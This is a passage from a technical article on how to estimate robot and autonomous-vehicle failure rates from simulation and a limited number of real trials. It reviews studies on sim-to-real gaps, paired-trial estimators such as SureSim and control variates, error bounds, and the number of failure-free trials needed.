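0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 ≈ 0.078

Most of this 7.8% comes from the near miss in M3, which stands in for nearly all the scenarios that were safe in simulation. But the researchers chose M3 because its settings were close to unsafe ones, so it isn't typical of that group. Using only S1 and S2 for the safe group gives an estimate of about 1.3%. Those two tests had no unsafe runs in a total of five, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 45%.

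The selection also left out a group of unsafe scenarios in which the pedestrian set off late, because they were hard to stage with the track equipment.

Even a precise estimate would apply only to right turns in front of a hesitating pedestrian, and it would assume that every delay in the range is equally likely, which isn't true of real pedestrians. To estimate a failure rate for ordinary driving, researchers would also need to know how often each kind of encounter happens.

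*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a cheaper way to check simulated failures. Their program searches labelled recordings of real driving for scenes that match a scenario, such as a car 4 to 10 metres ahead and outside an intersection. A developer can then run the perception software on the matching recordings to see whether it still fails.

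The number of matches could also indicate how common a scene is, if the recordings are a fair sample of ordinary driving. But very rare scenes may not appear in the recordings at all. The method handles only single moments, so it can show that the software fails to detect a pedestrian but not whether the car would hit them.

### Failures that the simulator cannot produce

A tester can check whether a simulated failure is real by repeating the scenario on the robot, if that is safe. Failures that the simulator misses are harder to find, because its results don't show where to look. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried to find them with a small number of real runs.

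A robot arm used a policy trained in simulation to push a T-shaped block into a target area from different starting positions. A small racing car used a conventional controller to follow a winding path, and the path's width and the car's speed varied. Each run received a risk score based on how poorly the robot did, and a score above a fixed limit counted as a failure.

For each robot, the researchers simulated 900 evenly spaced conditions at each of several levels of random disturbance. As their simulation-only predictor, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the risk in an untried condition from the results in similar ones.

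The second predictor also used 20 real runs of the arm or 30 of the car. The researchers chose the first batch from conditions that were safe in simulation, favouring those that would take the robot through a wide range of positions or steering angles. They then added one run at a time, each in a condition that the current model rated safe and that was far from the conditions already tried. If the robot failed, they had found a missed failure, and they updated the model.

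They tested both predictors on 20 new, randomly chosen real runs for each robot:

| Robot | Result of the real run | Correct predictions, simulation only | Correct predictions, simulation and real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Failure | 11% | 89% |
| Arm | Success | 91% | 82% |
| Car | Failure | 36% | 100% |
| Car | Success | 100% | 100% |

The main comparison, 11% and 36% against 89% and 100%, covers only the runs that actually failed, so "accuracy" here means recall, not the share of all predictions that were right. A predictor that always predicted failure would score 100%, so the figures for successful runs matter too.

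For the arm, the percentages fit only one set of counts: nine failures and 11 successes.

| | Simulation only | Simulation and real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted correctly | 1 | 8 |
| Missed failures | 8 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1 | 2 |
| Successes predicted correctly | 10 | 9 |
| Predicted failure rate | 10% | 50% |

The real arm failed in 45% of the test runs. The second predictor's predicted failure rate of 50% is close partly because its two false alarms offset its one missed failure. It is much better than the first predictor, but with only nine real failures, its true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

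More simulation wouldn't have revealed the missed failures, because the simulators left out what caused them. The arm's simulator modeled only the tip of the arm, moving freely in a flat plane, so it ignored the limits of the arm's reach. The car's simulator left out sideways slip, which grows with speed, and the real car began to fail at much lower speeds than the simulated one. Adding random disturbances to the simulated motion didn't reproduce either effect.

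The method worked well partly because only two numbers varied for each robot and the failures filled large, connected regions, so 20 or 30 real runs were enough to find them. That many runs would probably not be enough to find a failure that occurs in one condition in a thousand, or one that depends on a combination of many conditions.

### Errors in opposite directions on small vehicles

The cancellation in the invented table can also happen between different kinds of test. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16 scale self-driving car with a simulated copy. It tested three lane-keeping networks on camera images altered by either ordinary corruptions or adversarial changes designed to fool a network. Across 642 simulations, corruptions caused fewer and milder failures than on the real car, while adversarial changes caused more. A tester who pooled the two kinds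 could get roughly the right total because the errors offset each other, but they would no longer cancel if the mix of tests changed.

The cars' paths differed statistically between simulation and reality, even though the networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable. Small differences in steering can add up because each movement changes the next camera image, so a test of the network alone could miss the difference in paths.

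A newer study counts both kinds of error. In October 2026, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small rover that follows a taped track using its camera. They put patches of noise on its camera images and counted a run as a failure if the rover left the track. From 600 patterns of noise, they chose 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. They ran each pattern once on the real rover and compared the result with two simulated runs, which gives 120 comparisons:

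| | Failure on the real rover | No failure on the real rover |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| No failure in simulation | 28 | 31 |

Precision was 95%, so nearly all simulated failures recurred on the real rover. Recall was 67%, so simulation missed a third of the real failures. The second row is more worrying for a safety tester, because the real rover left the track in 47% of the tests where the simulated rover stayed on it. Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is useful for picking out promising tests, but that a safe simulated run does not prove safety.

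The recall of 67% also depends on testing equal numbers of simulated failures and successes, so it can't be carried over to ordinary use. If 95% of simulated failures and 47% of simulated successes led to real failures, recall would be about 82% in a set where 70% of the patterns failed in simulation, which was typical of the sets the search produced. It would be about 4% if only 2% failed in simulation, as in the pedestrian scenario.

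Some of the missed failures may be due to differences between the tracks. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns that left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues used different shapes to see whether their noise patterns worked on both, but this makes the comparison less useful as a test of the simulator.

They also found that patterns that made the simulated rover fail sooner tended to make the real one fail sooner, with a Pearson correlation of 0.617. They take this as a sign that simulation preserves the order of severity. But only failures that happened in both settings have two times to compare, so the correlation leaves out every real failure that did not occur in simulation.

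Testers can find out which part of a simulator causes such disagreements by replacing one part at a time with the real thing. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with another small car in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. In one set-up, the real car drove while its software received simulated images, and in another, the software received real images with virtual obstacles added. Differences between real and simulated images affected the car's behaviour more than differences between real and simulated motion, and only the set-up with real images reproduced the failures of the fully real tests. In PolaRiS, simulated images also hurt the performance of robot arms, but simulated motion did not.

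### How often driving research checks the outcome

Driving researchers have a strong reason to rely on simulation, because it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road driving to show that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (October 2026), Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests.

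| What the study did | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Compared simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions | 132 |
| Compared sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Used a fully real reference that included physical experiments | 50 |
| Reported safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Reported pass/fail or disengagement rates | 8 |

The categories overlap. The 132 direct comparisons, 56% of the total, include comparisons of images or laser scans for which no car had to drive. The number of studies that checked a simulator against real runs is closer to 50, the number in which the reference had a real scene, real sensing and real control. Even these studies may have compared speeds or paths without checking whether the car passed the test in both settings.

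A more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour, whereas a small timing error can turn a passed test into a collision when the car is already braking late. It therefore matters whether a study traces a flaw in the simulator to a changed test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies did this.

They use the term "false confidence" for cases where a simulator is more forgiving than reality and misses real failures. False confidence can put a dangerous car on the road, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time. They therefore ask researchers to publish the full pass/fail table for paired runs, report how often each kind of disagreement occurs, and separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit. They also want researchers to distinguish clearly between evidence that a set of tests can find failures and evidence about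 how often failures happen in use.

Official test procedures can also allow false confidence. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, checks its virtual tests against physical ones but allows the simulated car to have perfect perception. A test with perfect perception could not have reproduced the collision at GoMentum Station, where Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian.

If missed failures are much worse than false alarms, testers can set a stricter limit in simulation than in reality. In the GoMentum tests, they would have to raise the limit on the simulated distance from 2.5 metres to just above 5.85 metres to flag M3. This would catch all six unsafe track runs, but it would also flag 15 of the 17 safe ones, and S2 would be the only test that still passed.

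## Using real trials to correct or bound a simulator's error

If a simulator is usually wrong in the same direction, a developer can try to correct for the error. One way is to test a few policies in simulation and in reality, work out how the two success rates relate, and convert every later simulated result accordingly. Other methods correct the simulator with real trials of the policy under test, or bound how large the simulator's error could be. All of these methods need real trials, and how much they reduce the number needed depends on the simulator and on how rarely the policy fails.

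### Rescaling with a fitted line

SIMPLER's can-picking task in Isaac Sim is a good candidate for rescaling, because the simulated success rates were far too low but lay close to a straight line. Suppose a developer knows the real results of four of the five policies and wants to predict the fifth, RT-1 at 15% of its training. The least-squares line through the other four, calculated from the rates that Li and colleagues published, is

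real success = 0.169 + 1.606 × simulated success

The policy succeeded in 44.1% of simulated runs, so the line predicts 87.7% success on the robot, or a failure rate of about 12%. This is much closer to the real failure rate of 8% than the simulator's unscaled 56%, and it lies within the real rate's 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%.

The table repeats the exercise for each policy, always fitting the line to the other four.

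| Policy to predict | Real failures | Isaac Sim failures | Isaac Sim failures, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 8% | 56% | 12% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 15% | 59% | 16% |
| RT-1-X | 24% | 62% | 19% |
| Octo-Base | 71% | 99% | 93% |
| RT-1, start of training | 87% | 96% | 67% |

Rescaling cuts the average error from 33 to 10 percentage points. The remaining error is below five points for the three better policies, but rescaling makes the prediction worse for the barely trained RT-1.

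However, four policies are very few for fitting a line. The standard 95% prediction interval for RT-1 at 15% of its training extends 58 percentage points either side of the prediction, so it allows any failure rate from 0 to about 71%. That interval may be too wide, because it assumes that good and bad policies scatter equally around the line. The bad ones scatter more here, but four policies are too few to establish that the difference is real.

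The line also applies only to the task it came from. In the other Isaac Sim task, moving one object near another, an RT-1 checkpoint from 15% of the way through training succeeded in 10% of simulated runs. From that figure, the can-picking line predicts a real success rate of 33%, but the policy succeeded in 58% of real trials.

Rescaling becomes extrapolation for very reliable policies, because none of the four policies used to fit the line succeeded in more than 85% of real trials. The line reaches 100% real success at a simulated success rate of 52%, so any policy that did better in Isaac Sim would get a negative failure probability. A curve that levels off below 100% would avoid this, but the developer would have to assume its shape near the top. On the line, the difference between failing 1% and 0.1% of the time in real trials corresponds to about half a percentage point of simulated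 success. The four policies' real success rates lie up to 11 points away from the line.

The dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* has the same problem in real data. Two of its three policies succeeded in every real trial, although their simulated success rates were 30 points apart. A line fitted to all three policies predicts real success rates of 81% and 110% for those two.

Rescaling also assumes that the simulator is wrong about a new policy in the same way as it was about the old ones. In the Habitat study, the simulator's bias was larger for policies that had learned to slide along walls, so a line fitted to the other policies would have overestimated how well the sliding policies performed in reality.

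### Correcting with paired trials of one policy

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, from October 2025, presents a method called SureSim that makes no assumption about other policies. A tester draws a large set of scenarios at random from the conditions of interest and runs the policy in all of them in simulation. The tester then picks n of those scenarios at random and repeats them on the real robot. If Yᵢ is the real score in scenario i, fᵢ is the simulated score, and N is the number of scenarios run only in simulation, the estimate of the policy's real mean score is

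μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fⱼ

The first sum covers the n paired trials, and the second covers all the simulated ones. The second term is the simulator's average score. The first term, which the researchers call the rectifier, estimates how far that average is from the real mean. If the simulator always scores 0.3 too low, the second term is 0.3 too low and the first adds 0.3 back. The expected value of the estimate is the real mean however bad the simulator is, because the simulated averages cancel.

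The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even for small samples. For each candidate mean m, it simulates a gambler who bets that the scores will tend to be above m or below it. If m is the true mean, the gambler can't expect to make money, so the chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten is at most 10%. The 90% confidence interval contains every m for which the gambler has not multiplied the stake by ten. The scores only need to lie in a known range.

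The researchers tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, and added up to 2,100 objects from an existing library for the simulation-only runs. They evaluated two policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other was a version of π0 that they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box.

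For the tomato policy, SureSim combined 60 objects tested both on the robot and in simulation with 700 tested only in simulation. The 60 paired objects had an average score of 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in simulation, and the other 700 averaged 0.174. The formula therefore gives 0.058 + 0.175, or about 0.23. The 90% interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for the 60 real results alone. Getting an equally narrow interval without simulation would take real trials on about 80 objects, so SureSim saved roughly a quarter of the real trials. For π0, it saved about a fifth.

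These reductions are useful, but real testing still took most of the effort. The tomato policy required 300 real runs, because each of its 60 results was an average over five starting positions. The scores gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp, so the interval is for the average score, not the failure probability. Scoring every run as 0 or 1 would give an interval for the failure probability by the same method.

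The guarantee also requires the paired and simulation-only scenarios to come from the same distribution. The two collections of objects meet this requirement only approximately. In the π0 test, the library objects scored about five points lower in simulation than the paired objects. SureSim's estimate moves down by about the same amount, and this shift is correct only if the library represents the objects the robot will handle.

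The table summarises the tests. The third one dropped the hardest of π0's four starting positions.

| Test | Average real score | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

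With enough simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, so simulation helps only if the value in the last column is smaller than the one before it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey from October, gives the same rule for deciding whether to combine real and simulated trials. In the third test, subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance, and SureSim saved no real trials.

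Most of π0's correlation of 0.59 seems to have come from the fourth position, which was hard in both settings. Among the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which objects would be difficult. Simulation therefore didn't help in this test, the only one of the three in which the policy was close to reliable enough to deploy.

Running more simulations doesn't remove this limit. The researchers resampled their library to imitate up to 50,000 extra runs for π0 with four positions. The interval stopped shrinking within about 5,000, and after that only more real trials would have narrowed it further.

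### The correlation that saves real trials

SureSim subtracts the whole simulated score. A related method, known as control variates, subtracts only a fraction β of it:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βfᵢ) + (β/N) Σ fⱼ

If N is very large, the second term is almost exact, and the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − βf)/n = [Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, f) + β² Var(f)]/n

This is smallest when β = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Substituting that value gives

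(1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores of this one policy across scenarios. Real trials alone would give Var(Y)/n, so the tester needs only 1 − ρ² times as many real trials for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of them, 0.7 saves 49% and 0.9 saves 81%. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove the version for a limited number of simulated runs, in which the factor is 1 − ρ²N/(N + n).

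In SureSim's first two tests, subtracting the whole simulator score worked almost as well as using the best β. It reduced the variance to 0.52 and 0.65 of its original value, while the best β would have reduced it to 1 − ρ², or 0.51 and 0.65. In the third test, the best β would have been close to zero, which amounts to ignoring the simulator.

SureSim saved fewer real trials than the formula suggests, partly because its confidence intervals have to be valid for small samples. The intervals in *Sim2Val* can be narrower, but they rely on a variance estimated from the same few trials. When SureSim's developers tested both methods on artificial data with a known mean, the *Sim2Val* intervals in some cases missed the mean more often than they should have, especially with many simulated runs.

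The correlations that simulator developers usually report are a different quantity. They compare average success rates across several policies, while ρ compares the outcomes of one policy across scenarios. One can be perfect when the other is zero. Take three invented policies that each face the same 100 starting positions in simulation and in reality:

| Policy | Failures on the robot | Failures in simulation | Positions where both fail |
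|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 64 |

Across the policies, r = 1, and both MMRV and the mean absolute error are 0. Within each policy, the simulated result at a position doesn't help predict the real one. Policy A fails on the robot in 20% of all positions, and in 20% (4 of 20) of the positions where it fails in simulation. So ρ = 0, 1 − ρ² = 1, and pairing the trials doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed. The developer could still use the simulated failure rate of a fourth policy, but only by assuming that it would match the real rate as well as those of A, B and C do, which is the assumption behind rescaling.

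For policies that rarely fail, ρ is closely related to the simulator's recall of real failures. If a policy has the same failure probability p in both settings and the simulator has recall R, then

ρ = (R − p)/(1 − p)

which is close to R when p is small. In the earlier invented example, where 5% of runs failed in each setting and the simulator reproduced a fifth of the real failures, ρ is 0.16 and the saving is 2.5%. To halve the number of real trials, the simulator would have to reproduce about 71% of the real failures in the same scenarios. Even an excellent simulator may not manage that if repeated real runs from the same start end differently, as they did on the GoMentum test track.

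Luo and colleagues found both extremes. In one test, they compared a car's real drives through intersections with simulations built from recordings of the same scenes. The real and simulated distances to the nearest other vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulated ones, they estimated the average distance as precisely as 807 real drives would have, nearly six times the number they used. The correlation was probably so high because the simulator started from a recording that already contained the other vehicles. The test also estimated an average distance, which can be large even if the car occasionally comes dangerously close to another.

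In the other test, they measured how closely a four-legged robot followed commanded speeds. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs to 200 paired ones reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. But training used 50 of the 200 pairs, leaving only 150 for the estimate, so the variance fell by only 6%. Luo and colleagues say their method may miss safety problems because it estimates only averages.

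*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a successor method, removes the need for paired trials. It trains a neural network on whatever related data exist to predict the real outcome from information about the scenario. For a block-stacking arm, the researchers trained the network on 5,000 simulated runs of one policy, then on 100 real runs of another. They also used 200 photographs of the real table that did not come from any run. The method still uses real trials, kept out of training, to correct the network's predictions. The largest reduction in variance was 38.4%, in a driving test where a detailed simulation stood in for reality. The researchers leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

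Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that these corrections don't take advantage of how easy simulated trials are to run, because the scarce real trials still limit the result. They propose weighting the real trials unequally, using a set of deliberately varied simulators to help choose the weights. This weighting can introduce its own bias, and they prove that it beats a plain average only if it reduces variance by more than the square of that bias.

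### Bounding the error of a single step

Another approach is to measure how wrong the simulator can be about the robot's motion, then check that the robot would stay safe despite an error of that size. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) applies this approach to small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech, and to a four-legged robot. The simulator is a very simple model that describes each robot by its position and heading.

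They drove the robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its next position and heading with the model's prediction. They repeated this N times and took the largest error as the bound Λ. For a new random state and command, the error exceeds Λ with probability at most e, and the confidence in that statement is

1 − (1 − e)^N

Λ can be too small only if all N samples missed the worst fraction e of cases, and the chance of that is at most (1 − e)^N. For e = 0.05, 59 samples are enough for 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049. The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the robot is or how its errors are distributed.

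The bound from 600 Robotarium samples covers at least 99.5% of steps with 95% confidence, and it held when Akella and colleagues checked it against 2,400 samples. The bound from 100 samples of the four-legged robot covers at least 97% of steps.

Next, they added a random error of up to Λ to every simulated step and tested their controllers, the programs that steer the robots, on courses with obstacles. They changed the controllers until they could say with 95% confidence, using the same formula, that at least 99% of simulated runs would be safe. Then they ran the controllers on the real robots without further tuning. All 40 runs in the Robotarium and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded.

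This method has an advantage over a ranking score because it tests a single controller against a measured error. It also needs only short movements on the robot, not complete runs that might be dangerous. However, it doesn't establish that the real robot fails in less than 1% of runs.

The bound applies to one step, but a simulated run could last 200 steps. If the error at each step independently had a 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, about 63% of such runs would contain at least one error above Λ. An error above Λ need not cause a crash, but the bound doesn't limit its size. To keep the chance of any error above Λ below 1% per run, e would have to be about 0.00005, which takes roughly 60,000 samples.

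The direction of the error matters too. In the simulated tests, the errors were random and partly cancelled out over time, but a worn wheel that always pulls the robot to the left could steer it into a wall even if the error stayed within Λ at every step.

The percentage also applies to the states and commands that Akella and colleagues sampled. A controller that spends much of its time in unusual states, such as tight turns beside an obstacle, may encounter larger errors more often. The method assumes the robot knows its own position. A bound on motion errors doesn't cover the failures that can occur when a VLA policy mistakes one object for another in a camera image.

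Later work replaced the single number Λ with a bound that varies with the robot's state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested an earlier method of this kind that treated the simulator as having no random variation. They ran its controller 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random variation, and it collided 44 times. Their own version allows for randomness but bounds only the average error at each state. They measured that error between a simple model and a detailed simulator, not on a real robot.

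### Counting trials without a failure

The formula for the motion bound also applies to whole runs. A policy with failure probability p succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, n successes in a row rule out p with 95% confidence. The highest failure probability that they don't rule out is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Real trials, all successful | Highest failure probability not ruled out |
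|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing policies, practical constraints often limit tests of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. A policy that passed every trial could still fail in up to 26% of runs if it had 10 trials, or up to 5% if it had 60. Akella and colleagues' robots passed every trial, but those results alone are consistent with failure probabilities of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

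3,000 trials would take 300 hours at the Habitat study's pace of about six minutes per run. If one trial failed, the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same 0.1% limit. The result would also apply only to the tested conditions and that version of the policy, so after retraining the policy, the tester would have to start again or assume that it had not become worse.

Paired simulation can't reduce these numbers for a failure that the simulator never produces. If a real gripper drops a glass once in 1,000 runs and the simulated one never does, SureSim's only evidence of the drops comes from real runs in which they happen. A tester would need about 3,000 real runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one drop.

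Evidence about ranking accumulates much faster than evidence about failure rates. YUBI-Real2Sim ranked eight of nine pairs of policies correctly. Random guessing would get at least eight right with probability (9 + 1)/2⁹, or about 2%. Nine pairs are therefore enough to show that the simulator probably does better than chance, although its long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Those nine comparisons took 360 real trials. Running all 360 on a single policy without a failure would show only that its failure probability was below about 0.8%.
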